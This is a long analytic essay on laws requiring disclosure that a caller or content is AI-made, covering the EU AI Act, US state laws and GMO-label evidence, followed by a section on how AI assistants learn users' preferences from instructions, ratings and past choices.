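Article 50's second paragraph requires providers to mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists computer source code among the outputs that need no mark. The marks may be invisible to someone looking at a picture, unlike the labels that experimenters show to buyers.

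Under the fourth paragraph, deployers must visibly or audibly label two kinds of content. The first is deepfakes, AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission also counts depictions of things that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic AI picture of a lighthouse could need a label if people would take it for a photograph. In clearly artistic or satirical works, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

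The other kind is text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. A newspaper can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the substance of the article and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Checking only spelling and grammar doesn't count. European readers may therefore see no label on an article that an AI drafted and an editor approved.

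Most of the labels in the experiments on stories and paintings go beyond what Article 50 requires. GPT-4's short story for Abel and Johnson's study would need a machine-readable mark but no visible label, because fiction doesn't inform the public about current affairs. People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes don't have to label them either. Online platforms that only distribute other people's content have no labelling duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to keep existing labels.

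The third paragraph requires deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people into categories by their biometric features to tell people that such a system is operating. If the bank's software also inferred the customer's mood from her voice, the bank would have to tell her, even if it had rented the agent.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, helps companies follow the rules on content. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that the code generally asks providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking and deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, so the maker of a voice agent has to work out from the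 guidelines how to comply with that duty.

### Dates, status and fines

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI but not the duty to identify chatbots and voice agents. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and that deadline has now passed. The regulation also has the Commission assess whether codes of practice are adequate, instead of approving them through formal legal acts as the original AI Act allowed.

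The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the guidelines' content in July and planned to adopt them formally once translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). Its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

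National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

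### State laws in the US

Maine's law comes closest to the European rule. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to trade with consumers in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human. The ban doesn't apply if the consumer receives a clear and conspicuous notice. The law covers both spoken and written conversations. The governor signed it on 12 June 2025, according to Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), and it took effect that September.

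In Maine, the bank would have to disclose that its agent isn't human if the agent's voice could pass for a person's. It might not have to if the voice were plainly robotic. The duty falls on whoever uses the technology, so the bank would be responsible even for a rented agent. Arguing that a scripted bot isn't AI wouldn't exempt the bank. That argument is more likely to work in the EU, where the Commission excludes simple rule-based replies from the definition of an AI system.

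Maine's text sets no time for the notice. A bank could argue that it is enough to tell the customer after the sales pitch but before she decides. This matters commercially because Luo and colleagues' bot sold more when customers learned the truth at that point than at the start. A court could reply that the bot had already misled the customer throughout the pitch.

Other states require disclosure in fewer situations. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate with people online with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the user of the bot also means to deceive people about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. A seller who uses a bot to describe a real loan honestly might not meet that condition, even if the customer believes the caller is human. The law also defines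 "online" in terms of websites and applications, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary phone call.

Utah passed its first AI disclosure rule in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. The 2025 version requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if the customer clearly asks. But members of licensed occupations must disclose it at the start of certain high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive information or significant personal advice, even if nobody asks.

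California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing personal or emotional conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires the notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, with reminders every three hours for users known to be minors. Both laws exclude bots that only provide customer service, and neither is aimed at a bank's sales calls.

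The table compares the rules. The American entries other than Maine's describe the laws as they stood when they took effect or, for Utah, after the 2025 amendment:

| Law | Trigger | When | Who must act | Penalty | Does it cover the bank's call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with an AI, unless obvious | By the first interaction | Provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
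| Maine | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Not specified | Business using the bot | Action under the Unfair Trade Practices Act | Yes, if the voice could pass for human |
| California, bots | Intent to mislead in order to sell or sway a vote | Not specified | Person using the bot | None of its own | Probably not |
| Utah, general rule | Customer clearly asks | When asked | Business using the AI | Up to $2,500 per violation | No |
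| California, companions | A reasonable person could be misled | Reminders every three hours for minors | Operator | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | No |
| New York, companions | Use of a companion chatbot | At the start and every three hours | Operator | Up to $15,000 a day | No |

Federal telephone law also restricts such calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so a business generally needs a person's consent before making a sales call with one. Giving that consent is different from being told during the call that the voice is artificial.

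### Laws that provide a human

Neither Article 50 nor Maine's law entitles the bank's customer to speak to a person. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 requires large companies and suppliers of basic services, such as energy and telecommunications, to let customers speak to a person if they ask, and forbids them to rely on automated answering alone. It gave companies a year to adapt, until late December 2026. The law mainly covers customers who contact a company with a question or complaint, so it would do little for someone who receives an unexpected sales call.

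In the US, the Keep Call Centers in America bill, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would require call centres both to disclose their use of AI at the start of an interaction and to transfer customers to a person in the US on request. The bill is partly meant to keep call-centre jobs in the country, which disclosure alone wouldn't do. It will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending in early January 2027.

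EU data protection law generally lets people ask for a human to intervene when a company makes a decision about them entirely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A customer could use this right to have a person review a loan application that software alone rejected, but not to have a person make a sales call.

### The reasons lawmakers give

The EU justifies its rules mainly by the danger of deception. *Recital 132*, an introductory paragraph of the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to "specific risks of impersonation or deception". The Commission's guidelines add the risks of fraud, large-scale manipulation and damage to public trust. They also cite personal autonomy and human dignity, and say that people who know they are dealing with an AI can make informed decisions and avoid relying on it too much.

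The European Commission gives these reasons without estimating how often people mistake an AI for a human or how much they lose when they do. Elsewhere it argues that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI interactions and content from human ones, but it doesn't cite a measurement there either. It developed the guidelines through consultations with member states and other interested parties.

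Maine's statute contains no findings about harm. Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers* describes consumer transparency as the aim of the bill's sponsor, state representative Amy Kuhn, and reports that a legislative committee passed the bill unanimously. The "reasonable consumer" test bases the duty to disclose on the risk of deception, whether or not the deceived customer loses money.

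## Which evidence should guide disclosure rules

Lawmakers in the EU and Maine justified their disclosure rules by citing the danger of deception, but didn't estimate what disclosure would cost. The most striking evidence on cost is Luo and colleagues' finding that a bot making loan calls lost about four-fifths of its sales when it identified itself at the start. Both sides of the debate over early disclosure can cite this loss, opponents as waste and supporters as proof that customers needed to know.

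### The efficiency argument

The case against early disclosure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An undisclosed bot serves customers as well as a skilled worker does.
2. Disclosure drives most of those customers away.
3. Disclosure therefore destroys value, because customers miss a service they would have been glad of and the company loses sales.

The loan bot sold as much as proficient workers, so it was equally persuasive. But sales figures don't measure whether the loans suited customers, which determines whether the bot served them equally well. Disclosure doesn't always drive customers away. Chinese truck drivers were as interested in a load when the bot identified itself as when it didn't.

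The conclusion also requires that the lost purchases would have been good for the customers. Luo and colleagues give some reason to believe this, because they attribute the lost sales to a bias against machines that were in fact competent.

The main reply is that a purchase made under a false belief doesn't show what the buyer wanted. If customers hadn't cared who was calling, disclosure wouldn't have reduced sales. On this view, a larger drop in sales means that more customers had agreed to something they would have refused if they had known who was calling. But this reply is also incomplete, because people can care about a fact for a mistaken reason.

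### When a hidden fact is material

US consumer law has a test for whether a hidden fact matters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC (2016) restated this test when it addressed advertising in a deceptive format.

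The loan bot's identity would easily count as material, because it changed most buyers' decisions. The origin of a computer game might not, since Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers offered about the same whether or not they knew who had designed it. Even so, the FTC doesn't require a practice to mislead most consumers, only a significant minority.

The FTC accepts both stated and revealed preferences as proof that a feature matters to consumers. The evidence can be a reliable consumer survey, credible testimony, or a higher price for a product with the feature than for a comparable one without it. The FTC doesn't ask whether the preferences are justified. Consumers are injured if they "would have chosen differently but for the deception". By that definition, a customer who avoids bots purely out of prejudice is injured when a seller hides one from her, even if her loan turns out well and the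 efficiency argument would count her as better off.

A failure to disclose is harder for regulators to judge than a lie. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers thought Alaska Natives had made them by hand. By the same reasoning, a regulator who objects to a bot that doesn't identify itself may need evidence that customers assume the caller is human. A drop in sales after disclosure is indirect evidence of this, because disclosure would have changed little if customers had already known.

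Critics worry that regulators will call false statements deceptive without establishing that they mattered to consumers. ICLE (2017), a US research centre on law and economics, argues that the FTC did this in a case against the company Nomi, and warns that it could lead the agency to ban conduct that benefits consumers.

### One drop in sales, two opposite results

Suppose a bot makes 1,000 calls. It sells 50 loans if it doesn't say it's a bot and 10 if it does. Each loan is worth $30 more to the buyer than it costs. Ten customers buy in either case and gain the same $30, so the effect on buyers depends on the other 40.

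If those 40 value human contact, each might pay $50 to avoid arranging a loan through a machine. Buying from the undisclosed bot then leaves each of them $20 worse off, and disclosure saves them a total of $800. But perhaps they don't mind machines but wrongly expect this one to make mistakes that would cost them $50. The bot would have made none, so each misses a gain of $30 by turning down the loan, and disclosure costs them a total of $1,200.

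| Why the 40 refuse (invented figures) | Result for each without disclosure | Result for each with disclosure | Effect of disclosure on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They value human contact | $30 − $50 = −$20 | $0 | +$800 |
| They wrongly expect bad service | +$30 | $0 | −$1,200 |

The company's sales records would look identical in both cases. If a share *s* of the 40 value human contact and the rest are mistaken about the service, the total effect in dollars is

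40 × (20*s* − 30(1 − *s*)) = 2,000*s* − 1,200

The total is zero when *s* is 0.6, so disclosure helps these customers overall if more than 24 of the 40 refuse because they value human contact, and harms them if fewer do.

Some customers may also have bought only because they found it awkward to refuse a person. If the loan was worth $20 less to them than it cost, disclosure saves them $20 each by making it easier to say no. People who would never have bought also gain a little, because disclosure shortens the calls. If each of the 950 saves 30 seconds, worth 10 cents, they gain $95 in total.

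The $800 gain assumes that dealing with a machine is bad for someone who minds it, even if she never finds out. This is a philosophical assumption, and sales figures can't settle whether it is true. If only experiences matter, the undisclosed bot left her $30 better off. But many people care about more than their experiences, and wouldn't want a friend to fake affection even if they would never discover it.

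### Experiments that would separate the reasons

The company could test for mistaken expectations by telling some customers how well the bot performs. It would need four groups, one for each combination of disclosure and performance statement, because praise might raise sales by itself. In the example, all 40 lost customers would return if they had feared mistakes, and none would if they valued human contact. The test works only if customers believe the statement. An independent auditor's figures would be more convincing than the company's own, and letting customers try the bot on a small task first might be better still.

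The company could also offer randomly chosen discounts for continuing with the machine. This would measure how strongly people object, but not why. In the example, each of the 40 would need a discount of just over $20, because each expects to lose $50 by dealing with the machine and gain $30 from the loan. Adding credible information about the machine's performance would separate the two reasons for objecting, because customers who had feared mistakes would no longer need a discount, while those who value human contact still would.

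A third experiment would count cancellations. After selling loans through an undisclosed bot, the company would tell a random half of the buyers that the caller was a machine and give every buyer the same free chance to cancel. Extra cancellations among the informed half would show that some people object even after good service. A lack of extra cancellations would be harder to interpret, since cancelling takes effort and can't undo the conversation with the bot. EU law now rules out this design for real sales calls.

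### A right not to be deceived

Some supporters of disclosure think none of this evidence is necessary. Kantian philosophers argue that deceiving someone is wrong because she can't consent to what she doesn't know about. If so, the loan company wrongs its customers by passing off a machine as a person, even if they all benefit. The EU's appeal to autonomy and dignity fits this view.

Supporters of disclosure based on a right not to be deceived still need evidence of what people believe, because the right is violated only if someone is deceived. They don't need evidence of demand, because their case would be no weaker if people would pay nothing extra for a human. A patient's right to the truth about a diagnosis similarly doesn't depend on what she would pay to hear it.

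Critics reply that sellers leave out countless facts and no law can require them to reveal everything. A human agent may read from a script and use an invented first name, and few people would want a law against that. Deciding which omissions count therefore depends on what matters to customers. A defender can answer that whether there is a person on the line is more basic than the person's name. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about importance, so surveys in which large majorities want to be told are relevant.

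The right not to be deceived is also narrower than a general "right to know". It gives no reason to make a chatbot announce itself if the chatbot is obviously a machine, because nobody is deceived. A right to know might also require the company to disclose which model it uses or how often the model makes mistakes.

### What people would pay to know

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefers to ask whether the information is worth its cost. In *On Mandatory Labeling, with Special Reference to Genetically Modified Foods*, he finds that US agencies have treated the benefits of mandatory labels in four ways: declaring them impossible to quantify, calculating how large they would have to be to cover the cost, projecting results such as better health, or estimating what people would pay for the information. Sunstein thinks willingness to pay is the best measure in principle, but that a break-even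 calculation is sometimes the most agencies can manage in practice.

In the worse of the two cases, disclosure on the loan calls costs customers $1,200 per 1,000 calls. Leaving aside the company's lost profit, disclosure breaks even if knowing whether a human or an AI is calling is worth an average of $1.20 to each person called.

Willingness to pay to know whether an agent is human is different from the human premium. The agricultural economist Lusk (2016), in *The Benefits of Mandatory GMO Labeling*, stresses that the value of information depends on whether it would have changed what people bought. A bank customer who values a human agent but would use the machine anyway to avoid the queue gains nothing as a buyer from learning that it is a machine.

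More seriously, people may be wrong about what the information will do for them. In the loan example, the 40 customers who value human contact would each pay up to $20 for a warning that the caller is a machine, because it would save them $20. Those who wrongly expect bad service would also pay up to $20, because they think it would save them that much. Averaged over 1,000 calls, willingness to pay for the warning is 80 cents in both cases. But its real value is 80 cents in the first case and minus $1.20 in the second, where even an experiment with real payments would get the sign wrong.

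*Are Food Labels Good?*, a later work by Sunstein, acknowledges that people often don't know enough to say what more information is worth to them, and that the information may give them new tastes. A customer who learns that a helpful agent was a machine may stop minding machines, so the value she put on disclosure before the call wouldn't measure its benefit to her afterwards. The rule itself may also change what people want. In *Sunstein on GMO Labeling*, Lusk argues that willingness to pay to avoid genetically modified food depends on which labelling policy is in force, so a policy has no "true" benefit that an economist could measure beforehand.

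### What happened when food carried labels

Genetically modified (GM) food is a useful comparison because researchers have measured both what people said about a label and what they bought once it existed. Like an AI label, a GM label describes how a product was made, which buyers usually can't tell for themselves.

Surveys suggested that GMO labels would have a large effect. *Do Consumers Care about GMO Labeling When Making Buying Decisions?* (INFORMS, 2023) reports that 88% of US consumers strongly preferred labelling and 49% of adults thought GM food was less healthy. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) reports that surveys and laboratory experiments put the average premium for non-GM food above 40%.

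Vermont's GMO labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016. A federal law replaced it within a month, but several national brands had already begun labelling, and major cereal brands kept the labels until at least the end of 2017. *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2023) examined supermarket sales of breakfast cereal and found that the mandatory labels had no effect on demand.

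This doesn't show that shoppers were indifferent. People who wanted to avoid GM ingredients could already use voluntary "non-GMO" labels, and sales of products with those labels rose while Vermont was still debating its mandatory labeling law. Differences in public awareness linked to such debates explain 36% of the uptake of new non-GMO products across the country. A minority may also care much more than the average suggests. *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, 2004) reports an experiment with French consumers in which 35% wouldn't buy GM products, 42% would if they were cheap enough, and 23% were indifferent or liked them.

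The stated premium of 40% was therefore a poor forecast of the law's effect on sales. The important difference for disclosure is that loan customers had nothing like a non-GMO label to tell them who was calling, so the announcement gave them new information when they had to decide. The cereal label mostly repeated what interested shoppers could already find out.

Vermont's labels also didn't cause the fear that some experts had expected. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% there after labelling began, according to the University of Vermont's *Mandatory Labels Reduce GMO Food Opposition*, while Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) reports that it rose slightly in the rest of the country. In *GMO labels*, Lusk admits that he had expected labels to make people think the food was unsafe, but his research with Jane Kolodinsky changed his mind.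 AI disclosure could likewise make people more comfortable with machines over time, but an experiment lasting one phone call can't measure that change.

Sellers can react to a rule even if shoppers don't. Almost all US beet sugar comes from genetically engineered seed and cane sugar doesn't, although nobody can tell the refined products apart. AAEA's *A Sweet Deal for Genetically Engineered Sugar* describes research by Colin Carter and Aleks Schaefer that found Vermont's labeling law disrupted the normal relationship between the beet and cane sugar markets. A company that expects customers to reject a disclosed bot might similarly go back to human callers before any customer hears a disclosure. The cost of the rule would then appear in wages and prices instead of lost sales.

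### Unlabelled things that pass as human

A disclosure rule also changes what people believe about anything without a label. Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser (2019), in *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, asked 1,306 people whether they would buy strawberries, apples and potatoes. People were more willing to buy unlabelled produce if they had first seen produce with a "Genetically Modified" label. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that once some products carry the label, shoppers assume the rest are GM-free.

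Labels on AI content can have the same effect. Suppose that 40 of 100 pictures on a website are AI-made and the website labels 30 of them. Of the 70 unlabelled pictures, 10 are AI-made, or 14%, compared with 40% of all the pictures. A visitor therefore has reason to be more confident than before that an unlabelled picture is human-made, but would be wrong to assume that all 70 are.

She would also be wrong to treat human origin as a sign of truth. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues' *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) surveyed 1,354 people and found that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI pictures. Explaining the policy may not help. Mitrevska and colleagues cite research on credibility warnings in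 which unlabelled items still gained credibility after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

People also make errors when nothing is labelled. Chen and colleagues found that people tend to credit humans with the pictures they like, so machines get the least credit for their most popular work. Some readers make the opposite mistake and attribute human work to machines. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines reviews on Amazon, where readers can suspect any book because they can't verify who wrote it. Lawmakers therefore have to compare the errors people make under partial labelling with those they make under no labelling.

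### Wording and timing

A disclosure rule can fail to tell people what they need to know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a persuasive chatbot shifted opinions by 13.1 points when a prominent notice identified it as an AI, about the same as with no notice. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its instructions. If a law aims to protect people from manipulation, this is evidence for disclosing the purpose of a conversation as well as the identity of the speaker. The loan customers presumably knew that the caller wanted to sell them something, so the fuller notice might help them less.

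People may also ask for a disclosure that makes them trust the seller less. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study of news in which participants preferred detailed notices about AI use and human oversight. Those notices led them to check sources more but reduced their trust and subscriptions. A regulator who wants readers to be careful could consider the notices a success because of the extra checking, even though a publisher might consider them a failure.

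Later disclosure preserves more sales and lets customers judge the bot by what it has done, but it comes too late for those who didn't want to talk to a machine. It also may not satisfy consumer law. The FTC has treated sales visits as deceptive when the seller misrepresented their purpose at the door, even though customers learned the truth before they bought. A company could get much of the benefit of waiting by identifying the bot at the start and giving customers credible information about its performance.

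Another option is to disclose only when someone asks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) recommends training AI models to identify themselves whenever a user asks directly, partly because this works on any website or app and doesn't interrupt role-play. In its tests, how often models did so varied considerably between developers and between text and voice. Even if models always identified themselves when asked, this would help only those who ask, and a customer who is sure she is talking to a person has no reason to. Disclosure on request is therefore useful alongside a notice, but a weak replacement for one.

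### A guaranteed route to a human

In the loan example, disclosure leaves the 40 customers with only the machine or no loan. Suppose that they can also reach an equally capable person after a wait that costs each of them $5. All 40 then get a loan worth $30 to them and come out $25 ahead of refusing. The option adds $1,000 for these customers whichever reason they had:

| Why the 40 refuse the bot (invented figures) | Disclosure alone | Disclosure with a human option |
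|---|---|---|
| They value human contact | +$800 | +$1,800 |
| They wrongly expect bad service | −$1,200 | −$200 |

If customers can ask for a person, disclosure benefits the 40 overall when more than 10% of them value human contact. Without that option, the threshold is 60%. A lawmaker who doesn't know why customers refuse therefore risks much less by requiring both disclosure and the human option. But if 200 of the 1,000 people called asked for a person and each conversation cost the company $5, the staff would cost $1,000, as much as the option benefits customers. Whether the option is worthwhile depends on how many people would use it.

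### Voluntary "human-made" certificates

Sellers of human work could instead pay for a certificate, as food companies did with non-GMO labels. Only buyers who care would need to look for it. Adalja and colleagues suggest that voluntary labels may have made mandatory GM labels unnecessary.

The comparison with food labels has limits. Supermarket shoppers can choose a certified product, but someone who answers an unexpected call can't compare callers. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, "Not Genetically Modified" labels also didn't reduce demand for unlabelled produce. If people respond to human-made certificates in the same way, they won't infer that uncertified work comes from a machine, and those who mistake uncertified AI work for human work will keep doing so. Certifiers would also struggle to prove their claims, because no reliable test shows that a person wrote a paragraph without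 help from AI.

A certificate must also bring in enough money to cover its cost. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that their results offer "little hope" for using human involvement as a selling point, although a certificate for work made without any AI might be worth more than their label was. Writers who fear readers will suspect them of using AI have another reason to want one.

Voluntary disclosure by sellers of AI services is less promising. The loan company would have lost most of its sales if it had identified its bot while competitors kept quiet. If customers refuse to deal with bots mainly because of mistaken expectations, every seller has a reason to wait for the others to disclose first. A mandatory rule removes the disadvantage of disclosing alone because it applies to all sellers.

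### Matching the evidence to the decision

Lawmakers have to decide whether to have a rule, what notice it should require and when, and how much cost to accept. Each decision calls for different evidence:

| Decision | Evidence that helps most | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to have a rule | Tests of whether people mistake machines for humans, and surveys about rules that mention the drawbacks | The size of the human premium |
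| How to word and time the notice | Experiments that vary both and check what people understood and did | Surveys about which notice people like best |
| What the rule costs | Field experiments that measure sales and the reasons for refusing, and companies' staffing costs | A drop in sales by itself |

A human premium near zero is a weak argument against a disclosure rule, because people use the information for more than deciding how much to pay. It is better evidence about what the rule would cost sellers. If buyers pay about the same for a game when they know that an AI designed it, a label on the game will cost its seller little.

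Surveys show that people want to know when a sales caller is a machine, and indirect evidence suggests that many don't realise it. Both findings support a disclosure rule for sales calls. Whether such a rule harms customers, and how much, is unknown because no one has established why they refuse to buy after disclosure. A lawmaker who believes in a right not to be deceived can require disclosure without knowing this. One who wants the rule's benefits to outweigh its harms has reason to test the effects of telling customers how well the machine performs and offering them a human before concluding that the lost sales are a loss to customers.

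## Which evidence should guide AI systems that learn what people want

A disclosure law sets one rule for everybody, but an AI assistant that deals with companies for its user has to work out what that user wants. When it contacts a bank or an airline, it may have to decide whether to wait for a human agent or accept an automated one. It can learn her preference from what she has written, from how people have rated its work, or from what she chose when she handled such contacts herself. These sources can conflict, just as survey answers and purchases do.

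### Instructions, ratings and choices

Written instructions are the simplest source of evidence. The user types "get me a person whenever you can", and the assistant reads this before each task. But the user has to foresee the cases that will matter, and the assistant can't tell from this instruction whether she would wait forty minutes for a person.

Ratings guide an AI system less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a system's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters are often hired workers, and developers pool their judgements. Raters usually lose nothing by giving a careless answer, so ratings are closer to stated than to revealed preferences.

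Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, most such systems assume that people usually pick what they value more but sometimes slip:

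probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × expected value of the option to the person)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", exp is the exponential function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at very high β the person almost never slips. With only two options, the formula becomes

probability of choosing the machine = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of machine − value of human)))

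The system searches for the values that would make the observed choices most probable. Developers use the same formula for ratings, treating "answer A is better than answer B" as a choice of A.

### Eight contacts out of ten

Suppose the assistant sees that its user picked the machine agent in 8 of her last 10 service contacts. Each time, the machine answered at once and a human would have taken ten minutes. If β is 1 and values are in dollars, the formula gives 80% when the machine is worth about $1.40 more to her than the human, with the wait included. Two very different users fit that figure:

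| Explanation (invented figures) | Value of having a human | Value of a minute | Picks machine, 10-minute wait | Picks machine, no wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to humans | $0 | 14 cents | 80% | 50% |
| Values humans, but values speed more | $3 | 44 cents | 80% | 5% |

The user who values humans loses $4.40 by waiting ten minutes and gains $3 from talking to a person, so she is $1.40 better off with the machine. Observing more contacts with the same wait wouldn't show how much she values a human, because for any value she might place on one, some value per minute of waiting would produce the same 80% rate of choosing the machine.

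An assistant that has recorded only "prefers machines" will make mistakes when conditions change. If the company hires staff and the wait for a human falls to two minutes, the indifferent user would still pick the machine 57% of the time, but the user who values humans would pick it only 11% of the time. The assistant would keep sending that second user to a machine.

A choice between a human and an equally good machine, both available immediately, separates the two explanations. If she picks the machine, the odds that she is indifferent rather than values humans rise about tenfold. If she picks the human, the odds that she values humans only about double, because an indifferent user would pick the human half the time. The assistant could also ask, "If a person and a machine could both help you equally well right now, which would you want, or wouldn't you mind?" An indifferent user can then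 say she doesn't mind, which she can't show with a single choice.

The assistant may never see such a choice unless it arranges one. If it responds to the 8-of-10 record by always choosing the machine, it stops collecting evidence about whether she would have preferred a person.

### Past choices against written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared choices with instructions in an experiment with 267 US adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. The researchers gave the 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, and the instructions to another. Each copy predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants' bonuses could depend on either copy's picks, so they had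 a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An AI given a person's choices scored nine percentage points higher than one that knew nothing about the person, and an AI given the person's instructions scored six points higher. The difference between the two is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to only 0.4 of a choice in 13.

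Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose departures from the standard theory of rational choice. Easy pairs reveal less because nearly everyone answers them the same way. Similarly, a service assistant will learn little from seeing its user refuse a forty-minute queue, and more from a choice she finds difficult.

The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information in those choices can be put into words, but people struggle to do this themselves. An assistant could therefore write down what it has inferred from its user's choices and let her correct it. Ellis and Huang didn't test this correction step. The method also depends on the model, since descriptions that GPT-5.4 wrote and used reached only 71%.

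Participants varied widely around these averages. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, while the two did equally well for the other 27%. Participants also decided which copy should act for them. When one copy did better for a participant, the participant picked it 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A setting that lets users choose whether an AI follows their instructions or their history would therefore leave many of them with the worse option.

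Lotteries are a favourable case for learning from choices because the odds and prizes are all on the screen, and few people feel pressure to sound kind when describing how they gamble. With human service, a person may say one thing to look good and choose another out of impatience, and Ellis and Huang acknowledge that in such cases it may be unclear which is the true preference. Their scoring also treats later choices as correct, so if a person makes the same mistake in both rounds, an AI that copies the mistake scores higher than one that follows the person's instruction to avoid it.

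### Abstract priorities and concrete requests

Ratings raise a different problem, because people may not know which features of an answer they are rewarding. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality, creativity and safety. The participants then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a 100-point scale.

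The researchers first measured each quality from the text of the answers. They counted numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, for example, and cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't favour answers with more of its textual sign any more than other people did. The researchers then measured each model's qualities by how other participants had perceived its answers. With this measure, people's priorities matched their ratings, and those who put factuality first tended to give higher ratings to models that others found factual.

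The stated priorities were informative, but they described impressions, which a developer can't easily turn into rules about text. Some of the mismatch may come from the crude measures, since an answer full of numbers can still be wrong. Averaging over many raters also makes the measure based on other people's perceptions more reliable than a word count.

The survey never asked about length, but length affected ratings more than any quality in the survey had suggested. Answers one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt received 5.6 more points, after allowing for other features and for which model wrote them. People's specific requests were more informative about this preference than their ranking of the seven abstract qualities, which had no detectable relationship to the weight they gave length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length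 less weight in later ratings.

"I want human service" is vague, like the abstract priorities. It could mean that someone wants patience, authority to grant a refund, or simply a voice. An assistant would probably learn more from "I'd wait ten minutes for a person if the bill is wrong". This inference applies evidence about chatbot answers to customer service, but it fits the surveys in which preferences changed once the question mentioned speed or outcome.

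Personal information helped far less here than in the lottery experiment. A model of what people in general liked ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Participants differed in stable ways, but they had a median of only six conversations, and answers vary in many more respects than lotteries do. The models also date from late 2023. For an assistant with a new user, the evidence favours starting from what most people want in that situation and departing from it only when the user's own choices or requests are clear.

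### When people do what they regret

Behaviour is weaker evidence of what people want when they act on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive side, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, which decides whether to visit at all. They treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones.

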